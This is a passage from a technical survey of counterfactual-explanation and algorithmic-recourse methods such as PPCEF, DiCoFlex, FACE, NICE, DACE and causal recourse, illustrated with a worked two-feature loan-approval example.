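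Suppose the lender's threshold is the median density among all applicants, which corresponds to a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1.39. With L1 distance, the closest approved record that meets this threshold is (0.88, 0.24), which represents an income of £43,200 and almost seven years in the job. A loose enough threshold would give (1, 0), and the strictest one that any approved record can meet would give (0.68, 0.63). REVISE does not let users set a density threshold.

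In tests with a linear classifier on seven data sets, PPCEF met its density threshold in at least 99 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 39 per cent for the method of Wachter and colleagues. This comparison was bound to favour PPCEF, because the same flow guided its search and measured the density of the results. A separate check of plausibility gave worse results on home-equity data, where PPCEF's counterfactuals had an average local outlier factor in the tens of millions, although most rival methods did no better. Making counterfactuals plausible sometimes moved them much farther from the original inputs. On images of digits with 64 features, PPCEF's average L1 distance was 8.27, compared with 2.47 for Wachter and colleagues' method, but on law school data PPCEF's counterfactuals were slightly closer.

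PPCEF needs a differentiable classifier, and its experiments used only numerical features. Its objective has no term that keeps immutable features fixed or limits how many features change.

### Generators that answer in one pass

All the methods so far run a separate optimisation for each applicant. *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2026) describes VCNet, which moves that work into training. VCNet uses a conditional VAE that models the distribution of every class at once, so it can generate a record typical of the wanted class directly. An extension, ImmutableVCNet, handles immutable features.

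Nobody has a list of correct counterfactuals to train such a generator on, so DiCoFlex uses records of real people instead. For each training record, it finds the nearest records to which the classifier gives the wanted decision and picks one of them at random. It then trains a normalizing flow to give that neighbour a high probability. With plenty of data, the neighbours of the lender's refused applicant would cluster around (0.8, 0.4), the approved point at the shortest straight-line distance.

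During training, DiCoFlex varies the measure of distance and gives the flow the chosen measure as an input. A user can later ask for counterfactuals that change few features, or list features to keep unchanged, without retraining. Once trained, DiCoFlex took 0.12 seconds to produce counterfactuals for 100 people, while DiCE, REVISE and TABCF each took more than 1,000 seconds.

DiCoFlex treats the list of protected features only as a preference, however, so it can still change them. On census data, it changed race in about 5 per cent of counterfactuals when race was on the list, compared with 17 per cent when it was not. Someone using it to give advice would have to discard any counterfactuals that changed a protected feature.

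CounterFlowNet enforces such limits strictly by giving forbidden choices a probability of zero when it selects a feature and then a new value at each step. Furman and colleagues applied three increasingly strict sets of limits to a network trained without them, and 97 to 99 per cent of its counterfactuals remained valid. CounterFlowNet also makes sparser changes than the flow, because it stops editing once it has a good candidate. In the CounterFlowNet experiments on census data, the method appreciably changed 36 per cent of the numerical features, compared with 97 per cent for DiCoFlex and 98 per cent for C-CHVAE. The DiCoFlex paper reported about 50 and 58 per cent for those two methods on the same data set, so the figures depend heavily on the set-up.

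CounterFlowNet measures plausibility with outlier scores instead of a fitted density, and its scores were not always the best. On the Give Me Some Credit financial distress data, DiCE's counterfactuals were less outlying.

### Probabilistic circuits

Two methods from 2026 use *probabilistic circuits*, which build a joint distribution from three kinds of node. An input node represents the distribution of one feature. A product node combines features as if they were independent, and a sum node takes a weighted average of several such combinations, which allows the circuit to represent dependence between features.

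Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two equally large groups, junior and senior. Average income and average time in job are both 0.89 below the overall mean in the junior group and 0.89 above it in the senior group. Within each group, the two features are independent, each with a variance of 0.2. Across all applicants, each feature has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8, as in the lender's data.

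A probabilistic circuit can calculate the exact density of any record under its own distribution. It can also calculate the exact distribution of some features given the values of the others, which a VAE generally can't do. It can handle categorical features because an input node can list the probability of each category.

A fitted distribution can be wrong even when its densities are calculated exactly. The two-group circuit gets the lender's correlation right, but it gives the most probable approved record from the earlier example almost six times the density of (1, 0), when the true ratio is just over three. A method that used this circuit would recommend larger changes to applicants than the gain in plausibility justifies. Real circuits mix many more groups, which reduces such errors but doesn't rule them out.

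*PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) looks for the record that is most probable in the accepted class, among those that the classifier approves and that satisfy the person's constraints. Solving this problem separately for each person would be slow, so PAR trains a neural network to approximate the solution. The training objective rewards records that are probable under a circuit fitted to accepted people and improbable under one fitted to refused people. It also rewards the wanted decision and penalises extra changes. As an additional input, the network receives a summary of how distant and how typical the nearest accepted records are. A short local search then repairs invalid answers and undoes unnecessary changes.

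On census data, 93.6 per cent of PAR's counterfactuals were valid before the local search and 98.5 per cent after it. Each took 0.2 seconds without the search and 1.1 seconds with it. LiCE, which puts the likelihood from a circuit into an integer program, took 17.7 seconds, but its counterfactuals were much closer to the original records. PAR's better plausibility scores are hard to interpret, because PAR groups numerical values into bins and the scores for the other methods come from a density model of the unbinned data.

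The classifier's feedback matters because a record typical of accepted people isn't necessarily one that the classifier accepts. When Sabu and colleagues removed the reward for the wanted decision, 87 per cent of the network's answers on census data were still valid before local search, but only 5 per cent were on the German Credit data.

Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, produce a whole distribution of counterfactuals for each applicant. They start from p⁺, a circuit fitted to people with good outcomes, and reweight it in favour of records close to the applicant's:

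p̃(x′) ∝ p⁺(x′) · exp(−δ·L1 − ν·L0)

Here δ and ν weight the size and number of changes. Each cost is a sum over features, so its exponential is a product with one factor per feature. The method can therefore adjust each input node separately and then update the weights of the sum nodes, which gives the new distribution exactly, without retraining.

With the lender's true density for p⁺ and both weights at 1, CounterFlowNet would give (1, 0) about 1.2 times the probability of (0.68, 0.63). Without its plausibility term, the ratio would be 3.7, so including the density almost cancels the advantage of (1, 0).

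The method fixes immutable features in the circuit, samples up to 10,000 records and discards those that the classifier rejects or that break known causal rules. It then clusters the remaining records and returns a central record from each cluster. On average, 18.5 per cent of sampled records passed both checks on census data, 18.1 per cent on German Credit and 71.1 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. Everyone in the test received at least one usable counterfactual, but stricter rules could leave too few records.

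The table compares it with DiCE and LiCE. "Served" is the share of people who received at least one usable counterfactual, and "distinct" is the number of different sets of features that the returned counterfactuals change. The last two columns give the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more plausible records.

| Method | Served, census | Served, German Credit | Distinct, census | Implausibility, census | Implausibility, German Credit |
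|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 59.8% | 0.6% | 5.80 of 6.40 | 26.29 | 36.91 |
| LiCE | 89.1% | 99.1% | 1.00 of 10.00 | 12.11 | 22.35 |
| Tractable recourse distributions | 100% | 100% | 2.52 of 4.09 | 14.24 | 19.49 |

LiCE's ten counterfactuals for a person in the census data all changed the same features, so they amounted to one piece of advice. Sabu and colleagues write that their method had the best average plausibility on all three data sets, but in their figures LiCE has the better average on census data. On Give Me Some Credit, 6 per cent of LiCE's counterfactuals were valid in the PAR experiments and 100 per cent in those of Sabu and colleagues. The two papers set the classifier's decision threshold differently, which may explain part of the gap.

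The plausibility scores have the same weakness as PPCEF's, because they come from the circuit that generated the counterfactuals. If the circuit assigns too high a probability to a rare combination of feature values, the method will recommend that combination more often, and its plausibility score will be too high.

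## Methods that respect dependence without a generative model

Some methods avoid the errors of a fitted model of the data by working directly with the training records. Unless the records contain mistakes, every combination of feature values in them belongs to a real person.

### Returning a real person's record

The simplest of these methods returns the applicant's *nearest unlike neighbour*, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines as the closest training record that receives a different prediction. The method finds this record by measuring the distance from the applicant to every training record that gets the wanted decision. It works with any classifier, and it finds an answer as long as the classifier approves at least one person in the training data.

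The usual distances ignore correlation, however, and this matters more as the dataset grows. For the two-feature lender, the smallest L1 change leads to (1, 0), where applicants are sparse but not absent. With 100 past applicants, the distance to the nearest approved record would typically exceed the minimum of 1 by about 0.25. With 10,000, it would exceed the minimum by about 0.03, so the method would return an applicant almost exactly at (1, 0). This applicant would be real but unusual, and the advice would be the same as that of an independence-based method.

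Redelmeier and colleagues saw something similar in their 2021 paper with the baseline, which applies MCCE's filter to the training records that share the applicant's immutable features. When they enlarged the file from 100 records to the full census data, the average L1 distance from applicant to counterfactual fell from 2.92 to 0.88, but the average distance from a counterfactual to its nearest training records rose from 0.06 to 0.11. They suggest that a larger file is more likely to contain an outlier close to the applicant. The averages aren't directly comparable, because the baseline succeeded for only 13 of the 100 test people with the small file and for 93 with the full one.

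### Copying values from a real record

A real record usually differs from the applicant's in many features. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, compared pairs of records from different classes in 20 standard data sets. In nearly all the data sets, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs differed in only one or two features. Treating nearly equal numbers as equal produced more such pairs, but they typically remained rare.

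Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, therefore start from a real record and use only part of it. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the nearest training record that has the wanted outcome and that the classifier also predicts correctly. The distance is the sum of the feature-by-feature differences that the Gower distance averages.
2. List the features in which this neighbour differs from the applicant.
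3. Try copying each listed value into the applicant's record, one at a time, and keep the copy with the highest reward. Stop if the decision changes. Otherwise, repeat with the remaining features.

In the worst case, NICE copies the neighbour's entire record, so it always finds a counterfactual if step 1 finds a neighbour. The sparsity version rewards the largest gain in the classifier's score, and the proximity version rewards the largest gain per unit of distance. A version without step 3 returns the neighbour unchanged.

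Suppose the refused applicant's nearest approved neighbour is at (1, 0.5), with an income of £45,000 and eight years in the job. Copying only the neighbour's time in job gives a score of 0.5, which is too low for approval. Copying only the income gives (1, 0), which the lender approves, so both the sparsity and proximity versions stop there. The L1 distance to the applicant falls from 1.5 to 1, but the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean rises from 1.25 to 2.78. The new record combines the neighbour's income with the applicant's time in job, and there may be nobody in the file with both.

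Brughmans and colleagues recognise this problem and expect a mixed record to look less like the training data than either of the two real records. One of their tests supports this. They explained a neural network, then checked the counterfactuals with a random forest trained on the same data. The forest gave the wanted decision to 94 per cent of the unchanged neighbours, but to only 68 per cent of the sparsity version's counterfactuals.

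They also offer a plausibility version, which multiplies the gain in score by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. This version is a borderline case on the second axis, because an ordinary autoencoder is fitted to the data and can measure how familiar a record looks, but it doesn't assign probabilities or provide a distribution for sampling new records. The other versions don't fit any model to the data.

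Keane and Smyth also copy values, but they use pairs of real records that received different decisions and differ in at most two features to choose which ones. For a new applicant, their method finds the pair whose refused member is most like her. The counterfactual keeps her values for the features on which the pair agrees and takes the approved member's values for the rest. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021), a follow-up, describes such a pair as a template. If the result is still classified as a refusal, the method tries values from other approved records nearby.

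For example, suppose the most similar pair is (0.2, 0.3), refused, and (0.9, 0.3), approved. Only income differs, so the applicant's first candidate is (0.9, 0), which scores 1.8 and fails. If the next approved record is (1.1, 0.6), her second candidate is (1.1, 0), which the lender approves. The two existing approved records are fairly ordinary, with squared Mahalanobis distances of 1.3 and 1.4 from the mean, but her second candidate is at 3.4.

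On five data sets, real records supplied a counterfactual with at most two changes for about 11 per cent of cases on average. Reusing pairs raised this to about 40 per cent, and trying other nearby values raised it to about 94 per cent. Keane and Smyth argue that values from real cases should make the results more plausible. This holds for each value separately, and a pair shows that two people could differ in just those features, but it doesn't show that the copied values are compatible with the new applicant's other values.

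### Following a path through the records

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, return a whole record and also ask whether the data connect it to the applicant. They object to telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary when that may first require new skills. A counterfactual should therefore lie in a dense region and be reachable through dense regions. FACE works as follows:

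1. **Join the records.** It connects two records with an edge if they are at most a distance ε apart and the user's conditions allow the change. The conditions can forbid a change of sex, for instance, or a fall in age.
2. **Weight the edges.** Each edge costs its length multiplied by a penalty for low density at its midpoint. In their experiments, the penalty is −log(density).
3. **Choose the targets.** These are the records that the classifier approves with at least a chosen confidence and that have at least a chosen density.
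4. **Find the cheapest path.** Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths in a network, starts from the applicant. FACE returns the target that costs least to reach.

Suppose the lender's file contains the applicant, P, and four other people:

| Record | Position | Income and time in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | £30,000, 6 years | 0 | refused |
| Q | (0.4, 0.4) | £36,000, 7.6 years | 1.2 | refused |
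| R | (0.9, 0.8) | £43,500, 9.2 years | 2.6 | approved |
| S | (0.6, 0) | £39,000, 6 years | 1.2 | refused |
| T | (1.1, 0) | £46,500, 6 years | 2.2 | approved |

With ε = 0.7, P cannot reach R or T directly. She can go through Q to R or through S to T. Using the lender's true density and natural logarithms, the two paths cost

P–Q–R: 0.57 × 1.35 + 0.64 × 1.55 = 1.75

P–S–T: 0.60 × 1.45 + 0.50 × 2.33 = 2.04

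FACE returns R rather than T because the last stretch of the path to T crosses a sparse region, even though that path is shorter and T is P's nearest approved neighbour. This assumes both records meet the thresholds in step 3.

The result is sensitive to ε. At 0.5, P has no edges and FACE finds nothing. At 0.62, the edge from Q to R disappears and FACE returns T. At 1.25, P connects directly to R, so the path has no intermediate steps. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears. On their artificial data, the strictest settings gave no counterfactual, looser ones gave a good one, and the loosest gave a bad one.

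FACE can estimate the density in step 2 with a *kernel density estimator*, which places a small bump on every record and adds the bumps up. This estimate can be used to calculate how probable any new record is, so this version of FACE is model-based on the second axis. Two other versions infer density from the distances between linked records instead. One links each record to its k nearest neighbours, and the other links all pairs within a distance ε. These are the two versions in CARLA.

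Measuring density only at the midpoint of a long edge can miss a gap elsewhere along it. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) samples several points along each edge and requires the density to be high enough either at every point or on average. It also starts from a known counterfactual and builds a graph only between that counterfactual and the applicant. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also finds a path but uses a Bayesian network, a fitted model of how the features depend on each other.

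A dense path is weaker evidence of feasibility than Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest. P, Q and R are three different people at one point in time, and the file doesn't record whether anyone moved from one position to the next. The intermediate records could still be useful to an applicant as milestones, but some comparisons discard them. For example, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) takes only the final record from FACE and applies the changes in random order.

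### Measuring distance along the correlation

DACE can suggest a record that isn't in the file. Kanamori and colleagues look for the change a that minimises

(squared Mahalanobis length of a) + λ·(outlier score of x + a)

among the changes that lead to approval. The outlier score is the local outlier factor, and λ sets its weight.

For a linear classifier, the first term alone has a simple solution. If w contains the classifier's weights and s is the applicant's shortfall, the best change is

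a = s·Σw / (wᵀΣw)

For the two-feature lender, w = (2, 1) and s = 2. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix gives Σw = (2.8, 2.6), and wᵀΣw = 8.2. The change is therefore (5.6/8.2, 5.2/8.2), or about (0.68, 0.63). It takes the applicant to the most probable approved point, because she is exactly average and her distance to any point equals that point's distance from the mean.

DACE needs the second term because the Mahalanobis term measures whether a *change* follows the usual pattern, while the outlier score measures whether the resulting *record* is unusual. The woman at (1, −1.5), who earns £45,000 and has just started her job, has a shortfall of 1.5. The same formula moves her to (1.51, −1.02), which is about £52,700 after just under two years. Her squared distance from the mean rises slightly, from 15.7 to 16.1. If she stayed six years at her current salary, she would reach (1, 0), where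 the squared distance is 2.8. But the Mahalanobis term is 6.25 for the move to (1, 0) and 0.27 for the move to (1.51, −1.02), because people's records seldom differ in time in job alone. With λ = 1, DACE would prefer (1, 0) only if the outlier score at (1.51, −1.02) were at least about 6 higher than at (1, 0).

The solver needs linear formulas, so DACE replaces the squared distance with a sum of absolute values, ‖Ua‖₁, where UᵀU = Σ⁻¹. More than one U satisfies this equation, and two common choices give (0.71, 0.57) and (0.67, 0.67) for the average applicant, both close to the exact answer. DACE also simplifies the outlier score by using only the nearest neighbour. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues point out that the number of constraints for this score still grows with the square of the number of records. A thousand records would need on the order of a million constraints. *FOCUS* (2019), which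 presents a method for tree ensembles, compares it with DACE on only six classifiers because DACE could not be run on the other settings.

### Is a covariance matrix a fitted model?

DACE is algorithmic in the two-axis grid because it uses the covariance matrix only to measure distance. Estimating the matrix is still a kind of fitting, and with 20 features it has 210 distinct entries to estimate.

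A method that used the matrix in a fitted normal distribution could search for the most probable approved record, which would be (0.68, 0.63) for the woman at (1, −1.5) and for every other refused applicant. DACE's distance term uses the same matrix but not the means, and it gives each applicant a different result. The algorithmic label therefore seems reasonable, although it is a close call.

A distance based on the matrix also captures only straight-line relations, so it would miss much of a pattern in which income rises with time in job for ten years and then falls. The matrix has no inverse if one feature is an exact sum of others, as when the data include both total debt and its components. NICE and FACE don't need an inverse, but they need features on comparable scales. If income is in pounds and time in job is in years, income will almost entirely determine which records are neighbours.

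### When too few records match

Methods that return whole records need approved people who share the applicant's immutable features. Suppose the applicant is a 36-year-old woman and the bank has 10,000 past customers, spread evenly over 50 ages and both sexes. About 100 match her age and sex. If the number of children must also match and has five equally common values, about 20 remain. If the bank approved a quarter of those, the method has about five records to choose from, and the nearest may be very different from her.

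This is probably why the baseline of Redelmeier and colleagues did so badly with 100 census records, where both age and sex had to match. On the Give Me Some Credit data, where only age had to match and most people have the favourable outcome, it found a counterfactual for 80 per cent of people with 100 records and for everyone with 1,000. MCCE found one for everyone on both data sets with 100 training records, because it can generate new combinations of feature values.

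When features must stay fixed, FACE loses edges as well as targets. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that their implementation removes neighbours that break such constraints, but it handles only binary immutable features. Redelmeier and colleagues found that, on the census data, it changed an average of 1.4 of the two features meant to stay fixed.

Unusual applicants are difficult for FACE even when no features are immutable. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why a record counts as an outlier, reports that FACE failed to produce valid counterfactuals for this task. Outliers are often isolated, so there may be no dense path from them to ordinary records. Adding records can help, but CARLA's version of FACE stores an entry for every pair, so 10,000 records require 100 million entries. Sampling the records saves memory but removes some that could have formed part of a path.

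A bank could relax the matching by accepting customers within a few years of the applicant's age. It could also ignore age and sex when choosing a neighbour, then replace the neighbour's age and sex with the applicant's. The bank would then have to run the classifier again on the altered record, which would no longer describe a real person. For example, the record could combine an age of 36 with the savings and job history of a 60-year-old.

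## What a change costs when features move together

The cost of a counterfactual is usually measured as the distance between the applicant's record and the altered one. But when an applicant acts to get the loan, she may also change features that she didn't set out to change, so the effort she needs can be larger or smaller than that distance.

### From a record to an action

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a *structural causal model* to describe how a person could reach a counterfactual. The model consists of a causal graph and an equation for each feature, which calculates the feature from its direct causes and a background term for everything unrecorded. An action, or *intervention*, sets a feature to a chosen value, and the remaining equations then determine the resulting values of the other features.

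In their main example, a bank lends if an applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000. It refuses someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. She could qualify with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, if nothing else changed. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise of only $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, and the two together are enough. By their measure, this raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly, even though the resulting record is farther from her present one.

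In their other example, by contrast, a team wants to increase the yield of a rice paddy, and a counterfactual suggests a higher site. But if moving up 100 metres lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted yield at the new site may be no better.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove that, in general, making the changes listed in a counterfactual produces that counterfactual only if the changed features don't affect any others. Otherwise the person must also hold the affected features at the values given in the counterfactual. This may be impossible, and the usual cost functions assign it zero cost because those values don't change.

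### Advice that asks too much or too little

Suppose that in the two-feature lender example, higher pay makes people stay longer, and each extra unit of income adds 0.8 units of time in job. If the average applicant raises her income by d, she moves to (d, 0.8d), with a score of 2.8d. She needs a score of 2, so d must be about 0.71, a raise of about £10,700. An independence-based method would advise a raise of 1 unit, or £15,000, which would also get her the loan but is 40 per cent more than she needs.

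Now replace time in job with debt, so that the lender approves when

2·x1 − x2 ≥ 2

Suppose the correlation between debt and income is still 0.8, but now because people who earn more borrow more. The smallest L1 change is again to raise income by 1. If the applicant does this, her debt rises by 0.8, her score is only 1.2, and the lender refuses her again. To reach a score of 2, she needs to raise her income by d, where 1.2d = 2. This gives d = 1.67, a raise of £25,000.

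*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which a raise may not be enough, however large. A lender requires income to exceed spending by 1, and a refused applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If her spending didn't depend on her income, she would need 0.5 more income. If each extra unit of income raises her spending by α, she needs 1/(2(1 − α)) more, which is 2.5 at α = 0.8. If α is 1 or more, she can't qualify by earning more.

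The correlation is consistent with either causal direction, so time in job may instead raise income, for example because the employer pays for seniority. In that case, or if a third factor such as skill raises both, the applicant needs the full d = 1.

| What drives what | Raise needed | Score after the advised raise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income increases time in job | 0.71 (£10,700) | 2.8, approved |
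| Time in job increases income | 1.00 (£15,000) | 2.0, approved |
| Skill increases both | 1.00 (£15,000) | 2.0, approved |
| Income increases debt | 1.67 (£25,000) | 1.2, refused |
| Debt increases income | 1.00 (£15,000) | 2.0, approved |

Pawelczyk and colleagues object that independence-based methods underestimate effort. They are right when income increases debt. In their own example of income and time in job, whether they are right depends on what counts as effort. The raise of 0.71 brings 0.57 units of extra time in job, so the record moves by 1.29 in L1 distance, more than the 1.0 that an independence-based method gives. If only the raise counts, the effort is 0.71 and the independence-based method overstates it. Counting only the raise seems fairer when the applicant is happy to stay in her job. Extra debt is a burden, so there is a stronger case for counting it.

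The smaller raise also takes time to work. On the day she gets it, the applicant's score is 1.43, so the lender would still refuse her. She qualifies only after another 2.3 years in the job, whereas a raise of £15,000 would qualify her at once. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) criticises causal recourse methods for ignoring such delays and includes time in the cost of an action.

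"Raise your income" can also mean more than one action. A raise from a new employer, for example, resets time in job to zero. An arrow from income to time in job, with a weight of 0.8, can describe a promotion but not a change of employer. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera mention actions that change two features at once, but leave them to later work.

### Working out what an action leads to

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest record. They work out its consequences in three steps that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced:

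1. **Abduction.** Use the person's record to calculate her background terms.
2. **Action.** Set the features she acts on to their new values.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate the other features from the equations, keeping her background terms.

If each background term is simply added to the rest of its equation, the new value of a feature i that she doesn't act on is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + hᵢ(new values of its causes) − hᵢ(old values of its causes)

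where hᵢ is the part of the equation that depends on the feature's direct causes.

The woman at (1, −1.5) earns £45,000 and has just started her job. We again assume that income increases time in job. People with her income average 0.8 on time in job, so her background term is −1.5 − 0.8 = −2.3. The calculation keeps this term fixed and adds 0.8 units of time in job for each unit of income, so raising her income by d units adds 2.8d points to her score. She needs 1.5 more points, which gives d = 0.54. This is a raise of about £8,000, which is enough once she has been in the job for about 1.7 years.

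They tested the idea on German credit data, using an assumed causal graph and fitted linear equations. One applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The easiest action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. For 50 refused applicants, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39 per cent more effort than the easiest action with a logistic regression classifier, and 65 per cent more with a decision tree.

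The search for the lowest-cost action also considers the changes in the counterfactual, so when those changes work, the action it finds can't have a higher cost. The size of the reduction depends on whether the fitted equations are right, which the experiment didn't test.

Causal equations also allow a finer distinction than the usual one between changeable and immutable features. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may rise if they save more. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera call such a feature mutable but not actionable, and the duration of the loan was one in their experiment. Immutable features are more restrictive, because an action must not change their causes either.

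### DEAR: direct and indirect costs

*Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, by Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, presents DEAR ("disentangling algorithmic recourse"), a method designed to account for feature dependence without a causal graph. The user selects one or more features for the person to change directly, and a generative model determines how the others change in response. The model is an autoencoder whose decoder rebuilds the record from a code v and the actual values of the selected features. The search changes the selected features, keeps v fixed and takes the other features from the decoder's output.

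With a single selected feature S that changes by d, the squared distance between the two records is approximately

‖x′ − x‖² ≈ d²·r_S² + d²·Σ rⱼ²

Here r_S is the rate at which the rebuilt value of S follows the change, ideally 1, and rⱼ is the rate at which another feature j changes with it. The first term is the *direct cost*, which independence-based methods also count, and the second is the *indirect cost*, which comes from dependence. For the two-feature lender with income selected, r_S is 1 and rⱼ is 0.8, so at d = 0.71 the direct cost is 0.51 and the indirect cost is 0.33.

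Each rate has two parts. If the code is a single number, they are

rⱼ = ∂gⱼ/∂x_S + (∂gⱼ/∂v)·(∂v/∂x_S)

The first part is the change in the decoder's output gⱼ when S changes and the code stays fixed. The second is the *entanglement* term, which appears when the code depends on S. Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci warn that entanglement can inflate costs, and they want the code to be independent of the selected features.

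Suppose, for an extreme example, that the code simply stores the applicant's time in job. The decoder can then rebuild every record perfectly, but if the search changes her income and keeps the code fixed, her time in job stays the same. DEAR would return (1, 0), as an independence-based method would.

To discourage entanglement, training penalises the decoder's mixed second derivatives with respect to v and x_S. These were close to zero after training on all three data sets. However, they are also zero in the extreme case where the code v simply stores all the other features, so a low penalty doesn't show that v is independent of x_S. The indirect costs are better evidence, because they were substantial in the experiments and would not have been if v had only stored the other features.

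The experiments used census data, criminal records from the COMPAS data set and the Give Me Some Credit data, with a logistic regression and a neural network as classifiers. DEAR found a valid counterfactual for everyone in all six combinations of data set and classifier. On census data with logistic regression, REVISE succeeded for 35 per cent of people, CLUE for 38 per cent and C-CHVAE for 54 per cent. According to the authors, these methods can fail because the region a decoder can reach may end before the approval boundary. DEAR's median L1 cost was up to 49 per cent lower than that of the other autoencoder methods. It almost never changed sex or race, whereas FACE often changed them.

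DEAR's counterfactuals were sometimes less well supported by data than REVISE's. One measure of support is the share of a counterfactual's nearest neighbours that also receive the wanted decision. On the credit data, this share was 0.91 for DEAR and 1.00 for REVISE with logistic regression, and 0.94 and 0.95 with the neural network.

The main comparison included no independence-based method, so it doesn't show how much DEAR gains by modelling dependence. It also counted a counterfactual as successful if the classifier approved the record the decoder produced. Nobody checked whether a person who changed the selected feature would end up with that record.

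One case from the census data suggests they might not. The classifier predicted that a 45-year-old woman earned no more than $50,000. DEAR reduced her capital loss from 60 to 41, and the decoder then raised her working week from 0 to 24 hours and gave her a specialised occupation. People with smaller losses may well work more, but reducing an investment loss doesn't cause someone to find work. Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci warn against mistaking DEAR's output for causal recourse.

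The two-feature lender has the same problem. If income is selected, a well-trained DEAR would recommend a raise of 0.71. If time in job is selected, it would recommend 0.77 more units of time, about three years, because the decoder would raise income by 0.8 for each unit. Each answer is correct only if changing the selected feature changes the other one, so using it as advice assumes a causal graph, even though DEAR doesn't need one as an input.

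### What data cannot settle

A lender could learn which way an arrow points from an experiment. For example, an employer could give raises to randomly chosen staff and record how long they stayed. But even experiments can't always show what would happen to a particular person.

Plečko and colleagues demonstrate this with a yes/no feature X and a second feature W. When X is 0, W equals a background term U, which follows a standard bell curve. When X is 1, W equals 1 + U in one world and 1 − U in the other. Because the bell curve is symmetric around zero, both worlds produce the same data, even in a randomised experiment. Suppose someone with X = 0 and W = 0.5 needs W to be at least 1. Changing X to 1 raises her W to 1.5 in the first world but leaves it at 0.5 in the second.

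Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if the changed features affect others, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. They therefore aim for a high probability of success, assuming that only the graph is known and that there are no hidden common causes.

One of their methods uses *Gaussian processes*, which represent a range of possible equations, to predict the effects for the individual. It assumes that the background terms are additive and follow bell curves. It recommends an action only if the classifier's expected output exceeds the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty.

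The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect on people who share the features that the action can't affect. This estimate can be badly wrong for unusual applicants. If income increases time in job, setting people's incomes to £45,000 would give about 91 per cent of them enough time in job for approval. The method would therefore give the woman who has just started her job a 91 per cent chance of approval at her present salary, although the lender has already refused her.

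Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features. With a logistic regression classifier, advice based on linear equations worked for 19 per cent of people. Advice based on Gaussian processes worked for 100 per cent, at an average cost of 18.0, compared with 15.8 for a method given the true equations. The linear method's average cost was 15.4, so much of its failed advice probably fell just short of changing the classifier's decision. With a random forest classifier, the linear method's advice worked for 94 per cent.

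People's circumstances may also change between applications. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who scores 0 on an exam, needs 1 to pass, and would gain 1 by attending office hours. If everything else stays the same, attending guarantees a pass. In their model, the score also depends on ability, which lasts, and on stress and sleep, which vary. When stress and sleep change before the second attempt, her chance of passing is one half. They propose collecting data on the same people before and after they act, which would show how much people's circumstances persist.

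### When several causal graphs fit

The 2020 survey by Karimi and colleagues left partly known causal graphs and hidden common causes to future research. Some newer work still assumes a known causal model, including *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which leaves uncertainty about the graph to later research.

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for advice that works under every causal graph compatible with the data. In their example, a mortgage lender can't tell whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The lowest-cost action under each graph fails under the other, but setting both savings and debt works under both graphs at a slightly higher cost.

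The two-feature lender example has the same difficulty. If income increases time in job, the smallest action that works is a raise of 0.71, but that raise gives a score of only 1.43 if time in job increases income instead. In that second case, the smallest action that works is to stay 0.77 units longer, which gives a score of only 0.77 in the first case. The smallest action that works in both cases is a raise of 1, which is what the independence-based method advised. In the debt version, the applicant needs either a raise of 1.67 or a raise of 1 while keeping her debt constant.

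Sometimes no action works under every graph. Suppose the classifier uses only debt and the applicant can change only her savings. Under the graph in which debt affects savings, changing her savings won't change the classifier's decision. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second method that requires an action to work only under a chosen share of the graphs.

They tested both on simulated data, where they knew the true equations. In a loan example with four candidate graphs, the strict method found an action for 94 per cent of applicants when they could change their savings directly, and nearly all of those actions worked. When applicants couldn't change their savings directly, it found an action for only 20 per cent. With eight candidate graphs, that share fell to 2 per cent, but requiring success under only half of the graphs raised it back to 20 per cent.

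Relaxing the requirement can also reduce the number of people for whom the advice works. For chains of 20 features, the strict method gave advice to 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 251. Requiring success under only 80 per cent of the graphs increased the number who got advice to 436 but reduced the number for whom it worked to 184. All 436 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted equations, but that check doesn't reveal whether the true graph is among the 20 per cent under which an action may fail.

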